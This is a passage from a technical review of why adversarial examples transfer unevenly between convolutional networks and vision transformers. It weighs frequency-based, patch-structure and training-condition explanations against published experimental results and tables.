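Benz and colleagues filtered ordinary photographs before classifying them. Removing more of the high frequencies lowered accuracy faster for CNNs than for ViTs, while removing more of the low frequencies lowered it fastest for ViTs. These results indicate which frequencies the models use on ordinary images, but not which frequencies an attack changes.

Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbations instead. They first ran 40 steps of PGD on a model, which turned the original image x₀ into the adversarial example x_pgd. They then applied a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the difference between the two. The DCT rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with a coefficient for the strength of each. A mask M of ones and zeros keeps some coefficients and deletes the rest, and the inverse transform (IDCT) turns the result back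 into pixel values:

$$x_{\text{freq}} = x_0 + \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}} - x_0) \odot M\big)$$

Finally, they tested the filtered adversarial example on the model they had attacked. The table gives the accuracy of two ViTs and two ResNet variants at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The second ResNet had extra pretraining on 940 million images.

| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
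|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2% | 71.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation alone nearly defeats both ResNets, while the ViTs still classify a third to a half of the images correctly. The low-frequency part harms the ViTs somewhat more than the ResNets, although ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d differ by only about 3 points.

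The high band's larger effect within a row, even for ViT-B/16, does not show that high frequencies matter more than low ones, because the bands differ greatly in size. For each colour channel of a 224 by 224 image, the DCT gives 50,176 coefficients. The low band keeps 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, or 2%, and the high band keeps 192 × 192 = 36,864, or 73%. Neither band includes the remaining 24%. With 36 times as many coefficients, the high band could do more damage even if a model were equally sensitive to every frequency. Comparing models within one column is safer, because the mask is the same for all.

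Those comparisons apply the filter after the attack, so the accuracies have two possible explanations. ViT-B/16 may tolerate high-frequency changes, or PGD may have put less of its perturbation at high frequencies when it attacked the ViT. Such tolerance would protect ViTs against perturbations made on a CNN, but if PGD merely put less of the ViT's own perturbation at high frequencies, a CNN's high-frequency perturbation could still fool the ViT.

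Shao and colleagues also compared feature maps from the first block of each network. Edges and lines were obvious in the ResNets' maps and hard to find in those of ViT-B/16. But to get maps of equal size, they enlarged the ViT's input images to 1,792 pixels on each side, eight times the usual 224, so each 16 by 16 patch covered the area of only 2 by 2 pixels at the usual size. Fine detail may be missing from the ViT's maps partly because the enlargement spread it over many patches.

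### Cleaning up finished adversarial examples

Researchers can also test which part of a perturbation causes errors by removing some of it and checking whether the model recovers. Aldahdooh and colleagues applied several standard image filters to their 1,000 photographs, which they had attacked with PGD at a budget of 4/255. Median filtering and JPEG compression mainly remove high frequencies. Non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area, which removes noise but preserves contours. The table gives the share of images that each model still misclassified.

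| Model | No filter | Median filter | JPEG | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 35.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 33.2% |
| ResNet50 | 98.7% | 61.4% | 27.9% | 26.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 98.4% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 29.4% |
| VGG16 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 73.8% | 55.0% |

JPEG compression undid most of the successful attacks on the two ResNets and few of those on the ViTs, as the frequency argument predicts. VGG16 fits less well, because it is a CNN but still misclassified 73.8% of the images after compression. For the ViTs, non-local means, a filter that preserves contours, restored the correct answer for about two-thirds of the images (last column). It should not remove the attacks so easily if they had to alter the coarse structure of the object. These perturbations therefore still behave largely like noise, though of a kind that JPEG compression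 leaves in place.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also plotted the frequency content of example perturbations, and these plots contradict the argument. The ResNet's perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, while those of the ViTs were spread over the whole spectrum. However, the pattern changed with the attack, and the plots show only individual images, so the filtering results for 1,000 images carry more weight. The plots also show the frequencies at which a perturbation is largest, which may not be the frequencies at which it does the most damage.

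More recent measurements agree with the filtering results. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with only the lowest frequencies of each adversarial example and gradually added higher ones. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40% as the images became recognisable, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies brought in the effective part of the attack. At low frequencies, accuracy on adversarial and ordinary images was nearly the same for CNNs but differed by 10 to 20 points for ViTs. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on CNNs work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on ViTs through low and middle ones. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

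In the same study, ResNets trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) also showed a difference at low and middle frequencies. The frequencies at which a model is vulnerable therefore depend partly on how it was trained, even for the same architecture.

### Changing magnitude and phase

The attacks in these studies change pixel values directly, which may favour high-frequency perturbations and so make CNNs look weaker than they are. To avoid this bias, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that can also change an image's frequency components. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). With A for the magnitudes, φ for the phases and F⁻¹ for the inverse transform, the attacked image is

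$$X' = \mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\Big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{\mathrm{clip}_{0,\infty}(A \otimes \delta_{\text{mag}}) \cdot e^{i(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}}\Big)$$

Their main experiments change only one of the three δ terms at a time, which gives a magnitude attack, a phase attack and a pixel attack. The attack has no fixed budget. Instead, an optimiser minimises

$$\lambda \cdot L_2(X', X) - J(X', y)$$

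The first term penalises the difference from the original image and the second rewards a high classification loss. A larger λ gives a smaller perturbation. Kim, Kim and Lee then compared attacks at equal image quality, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the image has changed less.

The pixel attack was the most effective against the two ResNets, and the phase attack against the ViTs. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the ViTs were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to magnitude and phase changes. When the perturbations were very small, with a PSNR above 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase changes too. A PSNR of 45 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 1.4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Changing every value by 16, the full budget in Benz and colleagues'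 transfer tests, would give a PSNR of only 24 decibels.

These results refute the general claim that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but they support the claim that the two families rely on different frequencies. Although the phase attack could change any frequency, its distortions were concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet50 and at low frequencies for ViT-B. The difference therefore comes at least partly from the models, not only from attacking pixels.

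Kim, Kim and Lee also restricted the phase attack to one frequency band at a time. On ViT-B, the attack was least effective when it could change only the highest frequencies. On ResNet50, the same restriction made it more effective than the unrestricted attack. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes, so the optimiser had not found the strongest attack, and small differences between the attacks mean little.

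A further experiment combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixed images to the class of the image that supplied the phases, while ResNet50 assigned only 2.0%. Both models assigned almost none to the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes. Phase largely determines where edges and contours lie, so the result is consistent with ViTs relying more on image layout. It may also mean that ResNet50 classifies such unnatural images poorly, since it assigned 97.9% to neither class.

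### Robust and non-robust features

Differences in frequency could explain why transfer between the families is low, but not why it is asymmetric. Shao and colleagues propose an explanation based on the distinction between robust and non-robust features made by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. A non-robust feature helps a model predict the class, but a small perturbation can easily change it. A robust feature is harder to change. Shao and colleagues liken non-robust features to high-frequency patterns and assume that these are specific to each model, so perturbations of them should transfer poorly. Since ViTs are less sensitive to such patterns, attacks on ViTs should depend more on features that other models share.

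They present this as an assumption, and transfer rates within the CNN family contradict its simplest form. If high-frequency patterns were specific to each model, adversarial examples made on one ResNet should rarely fool another, but in Benz and colleagues' table they fool it about 81% of the time. CNNs could still share these patterns with each other but not with ViTs.

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites the original idea of non-robust features to explain why adversarial examples transfer at all: two models learn the same useful but fragile patterns from their data, and a perturbation that changes those patterns fools both. On this view, shared non-robust features cause transfer, so transfer is low when two models have few of them in common. This explains well why adversarial examples transfer less between the two families than within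 them. It does not by itself explain why transfer is stronger in one direction, because the shared features are the same in both directions.

Transfer can be asymmetric if the two families differ in how strongly they respond to each other's perturbations. In the extreme case, a CNN's perturbation contains only high frequencies and a ViT's contains only low ones. Transfer from CNN to ViT then depends on how sensitive ViTs are to high frequencies, and transfer in the other direction on how sensitive CNNs are to low frequencies. The usual asymmetry requires CNNs to be more sensitive to low frequencies than ViTs are to high ones.

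At face value, Shao and colleagues' filtered attacks suggest the opposite. Low-frequency perturbations lower ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy by 18.6 points, from 77.6% to 59.0%, while high-frequency perturbations lower ViT-B/16's by 42.3 points, from 75.7% to 33.4%. The comparison is unreliable because the frequency bands are unequal, and each model was attacked with perturbations made for it rather than for the other model. Even so, the table does not establish the sensitivity that the argument needs.

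Mahmood and colleagues found that the asymmetry reversed on CIFAR-100, which is a further difficulty for this view. A fixed difference between CNN and ViT features cannot explain why transfer is stronger in one direction on CIFAR-10 and in the other on CIFAR-100. The models may have learned different features from the two datasets, but then the explanation has to include the data as well as the architecture.

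### From a model's own robustness to transfer

Shao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Kim, Kim and Lee all test perturbations on the model used to create them. Their results concern that model's own robustness, which is a poor predictor of transfer. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, unfiltered PGD reduces both ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d to less than 1% accuracy. Yet at budgets about six times as large, most adversarial examples made on a ResNet fail against a ViT.

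Aldahdooh and colleagues connect frequency with transfer when they discuss the Square attack. They suggest, based on the frequency content of its perturbations, that the attack mainly affects local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive. They call this a possible explanation.

A direct test would take a perturbation δ made on one CNN, keep a single frequency band B, and measure the transfer rate to a ViT and to a second CNN:

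$$\delta_B = c_B \cdot \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta) \odot M_B\big)$$

The factor c_B would scale the perturbations from all bands to the same overall size, so no band would have an advantage from containing more of the original perturbation. Giving each band the same number of coefficients would avoid the imbalance in Shao and colleagues' filters. If the frequency argument is right, the high band should fool the second CNN much more often than the ViT, and the low band should fool the ViT more often than the high band does. The same test on perturbations made on a ViT would show whether it is their low frequencies that fool CNNs. If CNN-made perturbations transferred equally poorly to ViTs in every band, frequency would not explain the poor transfer.

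*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* reports the closest existing experiment. It measured transfer between an ordinary model and models trained on images with some frequencies filtered out. Adversarial examples transferred less in both directions as the filter removed more high frequencies. Transfer to the ordinary model also fell when the other model was trained on a narrower band of high frequencies. Differences in the frequencies that models use can therefore reduce transfer, which supports this explanation of the gap between the families. Because transfer fell in both directions, the experiment does not give comparable support for this explanation of the asymmetry.

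The fourth step of the argument also implies that low-frequency perturbations should have an advantage against models in general. Evidence from before the ViT is mixed. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) report in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that Zhou and colleagues improved transfer in 2018 by suppressing the high frequencies of a perturbation. In Sharma and colleagues' own experiments, restricting perturbations to low frequencies gave a clear advantage only against models defended against adversarial examples. It made no significant difference against ordinary models, the kind used in most comparisons of CNNs and ViTs.

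## The view that patches and attention obstruct transfer

Even if a CNN and a ViT learned the same features, a perturbation made on one might fail on the other because the two networks process pixels differently. The failure could come from the ViT's patch grid, its attention between distant patches, or the CNN's use of the same filters across the whole image.

The grid argument starts from how a ViT computes its tokens. If x_i holds the 768 numbers of patch i, E is the learned linear map and p_i is the code for the patch's position, the token z_i and the gradient for the patch's pixels are

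$$z_i = E x_i + p_i, \qquad \nabla_{x_i} J = E^\top \nabla_{z_i} J$$

In a ViT, all pixels in a patch share one token gradient, while pixels in the next patch get theirs from another token, so the perturbation can change abruptly at patch boundaries. In a ResNet, each pixel lies under 9 to 16 overlapping positions of the first 7 by 7 filter, which blends the gradients of neighbouring pixels. A perturbation made on a ResNet is not adjusted to a ViT's patch grid.

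This mismatch applies in both directions, because a perturbation made on a ViT is not fitted to a CNN's overlapping filters either. The patch grid could therefore explain why adversarial examples transfer less well between the two families than within each, but not why the transfer is asymmetric, unless CNNs are also less sensitive than ViTs to a perturbation's exact alignment.

The long-range argument concerns how much of the image each layer covers. A ViT can relate distant patches in its first layer. In ResNet-50, one position covers 7 by 7 pixels after the first layer, 35 by 35 after the first of four stages, and the full width of a 224-pixel image only in the third stage. If a CNN's perturbation disrupts mainly local patterns, a ViT could still recognise the object from the relations between distant patches. A ViT's perturbation would have to disrupt both those relations and the local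 patterns, so it would also fool a CNN. This argument predicts both the gap in transfer and its usual direction.

According to the shared-filter argument, CNNs are easy to fool because a local pattern that activates a filter in one place activates it anywhere. A perturbation from any source could therefore fool a CNN if it contains the right pattern somewhere. This would make transfer asymmetric, and it would also help perturbations transfer between CNNs with similar filters.

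### Two striped images

Benz and colleagues illustrated these differences by training a CNN, a ViT and a fully connected network to tell apart just two images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image showed a black stripe in the centre of a grey background, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. Each network had between 4.5 and 5 million parameters. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it has neither shared filters nor patches.

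They then attacked each network. The CNN's perturbation repeated stripes in the other class's direction across the whole image, while the fully connected network's had a single stripe in the centre. The ViT's perturbation consisted of square patches, which Benz and colleagues attribute to the way the ViT divides the image.

They also used two attacks, C&W and DDN, to search for the smallest perturbation that changes each network's prediction, measuring size as the square root of the summed squared changes to the input. C&W needed 12.55 for the CNN, 25.06 for the fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT, while DDN needed 17.36, 25.39 and 59.99. The CNN was the easiest to fool under both attacks. But DDN's perturbation for the ViT was more than twice as large as C&W's, so it was far from the smallest possible, and these figures reflect the attacks as well as the networks. *Robustness Comparison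 of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, an earlier version of the study by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, gives the CNN's DDN figure as 13.91 instead of 17.36.

An experiment with only two images, one per class, can prove very little. A network can separate them by almost any difference, and what it learns may have nothing in common with what a network learns from a million photographs. The experiment also did not test whether one network's perturbation fooled another, and Benz and colleagues call the link between shared filters and vulnerability "vague". The perturbation patterns usefully illustrate what each design can produce, but they are not evidence about transfer rates.

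### Moving a perturbation off the grid

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested alignment directly, though with a different kind of attack. An adversarial patch replaces one small square of the image, with no limit on how far the pixel values inside it may change, and leaves the rest alone. They compared two DeiT models with two ResNets of similar size that they had trained in the same way. The square was 16 by 16 pixels and covered exactly one patch of the DeiT grid. In their main test, the attack fooled the ResNets on 31% to 39% of images and the DeiTs on 62% to 63%.

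Then they moved the finished sticker and left the image in place. The table gives the share of images that still fooled the model.

| Distance moved | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |

How well a sticker works against a transformer clearly depends on its alignment with the patch grid. On DeiT-small, a sticker moved by a whole patch worked about 30 times as often as one moved by a single pixel. Larger stickers, 112 pixels wide, showed a similar pattern, fooling DeiT-small on 34.5% of images after a move of 16 pixels and on about 5% after a move of 4.

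The ResNet results count against the shared-filter argument. ResNet50's final grid has one position for every 32 pixels, so moving the sticker 32 pixels should shift the network's internal responses by exactly one position, and averaging over the grid should preserve much of the sticker's effect. The sticker instead lost nearly all of its effect when moved, so that effect must have depended on the surrounding pixels. The ResNets were also at least as sensitive to a one-pixel move as the DeiTs, which undermines the extra assumption the grid argument needs in order to explain the asymmetry.

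The effect of a perturbation depends on its position or surroundings in transformers too. *Patch-Fool* (2022) reports that a perturbation made for the central patch of an image lowered the accuracy of two DeiT models more when moved to a neighbouring patch than to a distant one.

A sticker made for an off-grid position is much more effective than one moved there afterwards. When Gu and colleagues placed stickers at random positions before computing them, the success rate on DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) searched for the best position in each image, comparing stickers that covered one patch with stickers centred on the corner where four patches meet. The aligned stickers raised DeiT-S's loss more, but both kinds reduced its accuracy to 0%. On XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains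 convolutional layers, the off-grid stickers were slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 4.9%, compared with 6.7% for the aligned ones.

In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Mingzhen Shao (2023) trained a single sticker to work on any image at any position. At 80 by 80 pixels, about 13% of the image, it made ViT-B/16 predict the attacker's chosen class for 97.1% of images. A perturbation can therefore fool a ViT without being aligned with its patch grid. The grid does weaken perturbations computed for a different alignment, and those made on a CNN are computed without regard to the grid.

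In all these tests, the attacker knows the target model. When Gu and colleagues tried their small stickers on models other than the ones they were made for, the success rate was at most 2.2% for any pair. Stickers transferred between the two DeiTs, which share a grid, no more often than between DeiT-tiny and the ResNets.

### Matching the patch size

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) perturbed the whole image, as most transfer studies do. They found that patch size affected transfer between transformers more than model size did, and they describe transfer between those with the same patch size as "extremely high". When they tested perturbations from ViTs with different patch sizes on CNNs, they found no pattern.

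The grid argument predicts that adversarial examples transfer better between two transformers with the same patch size and image size, because their patch boundaries coincide, than between a transformer and a CNN, which has no such boundaries. But patch size also affects how a model represents the image. A ViT with 32-pixel patches has 49 tokens, compared with 196 for one with 16-pixel patches, and must compress four times as many pixels into each. Two models with the same patch size may therefore learn more similar features, which would also raise transfer.

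Sharing a patch grid does not guarantee high transfer. Yu and colleagues made adversarial examples on ViT-B/16 with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. These fooled other transformers with 16-pixel patches at rates from 26% to 58%. The rate was 57.6% for ViT-S/16 and 29.5% for DeiT-B/16, which has the same architecture as the source but was trained differently.

Another of their attacks, the translation-invariant attack (TI), provides an indirect test of alignment. It averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, which in effect blurs the gradient and should soften any abrupt changes at patch boundaries.

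| Source and target | PGD | TI |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-S/16 | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 to DeiT-B/16 | 29.5% | 15.6% |
| ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 49.0% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG16 | 40.9% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Blurring lowered transfer between the transformers and left transfer from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 unchanged, as one would expect if only transformers benefit from exact alignment. However, it also lowered transfer from ResNet-50 to two other CNNs, which have no patch grid. The loss between transformers may have little to do with the grid, and blurring may instead remove fine details that similar models share.

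Universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a model on most images, are a more serious problem for the grid argument. Benz and colleagues computed such patterns at a budget of 10/255, and those made on ViTs had visible tiles that followed the patches. If the grid argument were right, these patterns would transfer much better between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, which share a grid, than to ResNets. Patterns made on one ViT fooled the other 37% of the time on average, and fooled ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 39% of the time. Subtracting the errors the models make without the perturbation leaves 27 and 28 points. For these perturbations, sharing a grid gave no advantage, and a tiled pattern did not prevent transfer to CNNs. Perturbations made for individual images, however, do transfer much better between the two ViTs than to the ResNets.

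### Local windows and global attention

The Swin transformer allows a partial test of the long-range argument. It restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring patches and shifts the windows from layer to layer, so distant parts of the image interact only in later layers, as in a CNN. If global attention protects a ViT against a CNN's perturbations, they should fool Swin more easily than a ViT.

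Yu and colleagues' results give little sign that Swin is much easier to fool than other vision transformers. PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B 2.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% for ViT-B/16 and 2.4% for DeiT-B/16. These rates are so low that a difference would be hard to detect. With a stronger attack, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through ResNet's shortcut connections, the rates were 14.6%, 13.4% and 12.4%. Swin's rate was still far closer to those of the other transformers than to DenseNet-121's 84.6%. The comparison is imperfect because this Swin model also has smaller patches (4 by 4 pixels) and was trained differently.

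Sticker attacks give conflicting results about Swin. Gu and colleagues found it as robust as CNNs and suggest that one small sticker cannot dominate attention that is confined to windows. Shao found it much more vulnerable than ViT-B/16: a universal sticker of 48 by 48 pixels succeeded 59.5% of the time against Swin and 6.7% against ViT-B/16. The attacks differ too much to tell which result reflects the effect of the windows.

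There is better evidence that the two families combine information from across the image differently. Gu and colleagues' stickers were about equally effective everywhere on the DeiTs but most effective near the centre on the ResNets, even for photographs with the main object in a corner. They suggest that central pixels influence more units in a ResNet. This supports the premise of the long-range argument but does not show whether global attention blocks a perturbation made on a CNN.

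Attention could also block such a perturbation by giving less weight to damaged patches. Gu and colleagues corrupted random patches with ordinary distortions such as noise and blur. When they corrupted 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet50 misclassified 18.2%, and DeiT's attention largely avoided the corrupted patches. If a CNN's perturbation affects a ViT like ordinary damage, attention might suppress it. A CNN has no equivalent protection against a ViT's perturbation, so this would explain the direction of the asymmetry. But the attacks in transfer studies change every patch, leaving no clean ones to attend to. When Gu and colleagues corrupted all 196 patches, DeiT-small's relative advantage was much smaller, with an error rate of 38.9% compared with 49.8% for ResNet50. The rates for DeiT-tiny and ResNet18 were 55.9% and 61.3%.

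### Structure and the direction of transfer

The results for universal perturbations also show that structure might explain the target side of the asymmetry. Perturbations made on either of the two ResNets fooled the other 63% of the time, but they fooled the ViTs only 12% of the time on average, hardly more than the ViTs' ordinary error rate of 10%. The asymmetry is 27 points. Splitting it as before into a source part (S) and a target part (T) gives S = 0.5 and T = 26.4, so nearly all of it arises because the ResNets are easier targets.

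The shared-filter argument predicts this result. A universal perturbation cannot rely on the details of a particular image, so it needs patterns that work in many contexts, which shared filters should make most effective. The failure of the moved stickers is consistent with this, because Gu and colleagues had tuned them to one image and one position. But the ResNets may be more sensitive than the ViTs to any change of 10/255, and ruling this out would require a comparison with random noise of that size. Shared filters in the target also do not explain the ViTs' strength as sources, which accounted for more than half of the asymmetry in the ImageNet comparisons for perturbations made on individual images.

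*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that attacks transfer better, including to CNNs, when they ignore the gradients through attention. It concludes that the features and built-in tendencies of CNNs and vision transformers are less different than they might seem. If so, some of the measured gap comes from the attack rather than from an incompatibility between patches and filters.

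The reversal on CIFAR-100 is as hard to explain by structure alone as by fixed differences in features, because Mahmood and colleagues used the same architectures on both CIFAR datasets. A fixed structural difference could still explain the gap between families, which was large on both.

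## The view that training and test conditions make the difference

Most transfer studies compare ready-made models, which differ in more than architecture. ViTs usually have more pretraining than standard ResNets, and the models may also differ in data augmentation, image size, number of parameters and accuracy. If these conditions cause the family gap and the asymmetry, they should also affect transfer between two models of the same family. Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet results allow this check because they include two BiT models and a ViT with larger input images.

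### Asymmetry between two kinds of CNN

BiT-50x1 is a variant of ResNet-50 with the large-scale pretraining that ViTs usually receive. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50x1 55.3% of the time, while those made on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-50 24.7% of the time. This 30.6-point gap between two convolutional networks is larger than the 24.9-point gap between ViT-L-16 and ResNet-50 (43.7% and 18.8%).

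The next table averages the rates over two models of each kind: ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16 with 224-pixel inputs, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and BiT-50x1 and BiT-152x4. The differences are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Models compared | First to second | Second to first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and ResNet | 42.2% | 22.7% | 19.5 points |
| ResNet and BiT | 40.2% | 17.6% | 22.5 points |
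| ViT and BiT | 33.8% | 8.5% | 25.3 points |

Transfer can also be low between two CNNs. The transfer rate between ResNets and BiT models, averaged over both directions, is 28.9%, lower than the 32.4% between ViTs and ResNets. Adversarial examples made on one BiT model fool the other only 24.9% or 28.0% of the time, depending on the direction, an exception that Mahmood and colleagues point out.

In the table, though, the BiT models are weaker sources than the ResNets and, on average, easier targets. If pretraining on a large dataset made a model a stronger source and a harder target, the BiT models should have the same advantage over the ResNets as the ViTs do, so the table does not support the simplest version of the pretraining explanation. However, BiT models also normalise their internal activations differently from standard ResNets, and BiT-152x4 is far larger than either ResNet, so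 pretraining may not be responsible for the BiT results.

ViT-B-16 and BiT-50x1 are the most closely matched pair in the table. Both had large-scale pretraining, and their accuracies on ordinary images are almost equal, at 80.3% and 79.9%. Yet the ViT's adversarial examples fooled the BiT model 40.8% of the time, while the BiT model's fooled the ViT 9.8% of the time. This 31-point gap remains even with pretraining and accuracy matched, although the ViT has more than three times as many parameters.

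Accuracy alone does not predict the direction any better. ResNet-50, the least accurate model in the comparison at 74.5%, does worse than the ViTs as both source and target, but it is a much stronger source than the more accurate BiT-50x1.

Pretraining is a more plausible explanation for the reversal on CIFAR-100, which involved ResNets that were not pretrained. When the pretrained BiT models replace them, the average rates are 51.9% from ViT to CNN and 24.7% from CNN to ViT, so the asymmetry changes from −9 to +27 points.

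### Larger input images

Mahmood and colleagues also tested a version of ViT-L-16 that takes images of 512 by 512 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, it processes 1,024 tokens instead of 196.

| Other model | From ViT-L-16 (224) | To ViT-L-16 (224) | From ViT-L-16 (512) | To ViT-L-16 (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.7% | 18.8% | 28.4% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 40.8% | 22.1% | 23.2% | 26.6% |
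| BiT-50x1 | 40.0% | 8.4% | 34.3% | 11.8% |
| BiT-152x4 | 26.9% | 7.6% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The asymmetry with ResNet-50 falls from 24.9 to 3.7 points, and with ResNet-152 it changes sign. Most of the change occurs because adversarial examples made on the ViT transfer less well. Resizing is a plausible cause, since shrinking an image from 512 to 224 pixels on each side merges about five pixels into one, which would average out the finest parts of a perturbation.

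Image size can produce an asymmetry even between two versions of one architecture. Adversarial examples made on the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled the 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% in the reverse direction. This 21-point difference is about as large as the average asymmetry between ViTs and ResNets.

Still, image size does not explain the usual result, because the two smaller ViTs show the full asymmetry with 224-pixel images, the standard size for a ResNet. Larger inputs seem to hide the asymmetry in this case, but the 512-pixel ViT still shows asymmetries of 22.5 and 12.8 points against the two BiT models.

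### Controlled comparisons of robustness

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared small CNNs with much larger transformers trained in different ways. They instead compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, with about 22 million, training both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The models reached accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%.

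Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, neither model classified any image correctly at a budget of 4/255. Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially, and against 100 steps of PGD, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 32.3% and DeiT-S 40.3%. The difference disappeared when they replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother one that transformers use. They count this as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network, so the result also shows how hard it is to separate training from architecture.

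A second experiment isolated the effect of data augmentation. The attack pasted four textured patches onto each image, covering at most 10% of it. ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of these images correctly and DeiT-S 47.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation. Bai and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 with two of the methods used for DeiT-S, CutMix (which pastes part of one training image into another) and RandAug (which applies random distortions). Its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, above that of DeiT-S, so the original 28-point gap came from augmentation rather than architecture.

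Some differences remained. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while ResNet-50 scored 6.3% with its best training recipe. Bai and colleagues attribute this advantage to the transformer's architecture.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticise this kind of matching because shorter training and weaker augmentation made DeiT perform well below its best. They kept each family's own training recipe and compared models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-XL, a CNN with transformer-like design choices, had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A, at 61.1%. Swin-L reached 59.5%, ViT-L/16 47.1% and the best BiT model, also a CNN, 30.8%. The gap between the two CNNs was 30 points, compared with less than 2 between the best CNN and the best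 transformer.

They also found that preparing the input images differently at test time raised the accuracy of BiT-R50x1 from 74.0% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A.

Neither study measured transfer. Bai and colleagues attacked each model directly. Pinto and colleagues studied unusual photographs, confidence estimates and the detection of unfamiliar images, and made no adversarial examples for their main comparisons. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) is also about unusual images, and reports that redesigned CNNs can outperform transformers on them. These studies undermine general claims about which family is more robust. They don't show whether matched training would remove the asymmetry, because two models can be equally robust to direct attack and still differ in how well their adversarial examples transfer.

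### Adversarially trained source models

Training can change how useful a model is as a source of transferable adversarial examples, even if its architecture stays the same. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) showed this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* with ResNet-50 models given mild adversarial training. They limited the size of the training perturbations, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, to 0.1 or 1. A perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by only about 0.7 on the 0-to-255 scale.

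Their attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the target model predicted one particular wrong class, which is much harder to achieve than an arbitrary error. The table gives success rates for their most effective loss function at a budget of 16/255. CLIP is trained to match images with text. Both transformers in the table use 32-pixel patches.

| ResNet-50 source | Average of eight CNN targets | ViT target | CLIP target |
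|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial training, limit 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

With ordinary training, the attack succeeded 11 times as often on the CNNs as on the ViT. With a limit of 1, it succeeded only 1.6 times as often. Much of the barrier to transfer from a CNN to a ViT therefore depended on how the CNN was trained. Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every model they tested. They also suggest that more robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary models use, so adversarial examples made on the more robust networks leave those features unchanged. They made adversarial examples only on ResNet-50, so their results do not cover transfer from ViTs to CNNs.

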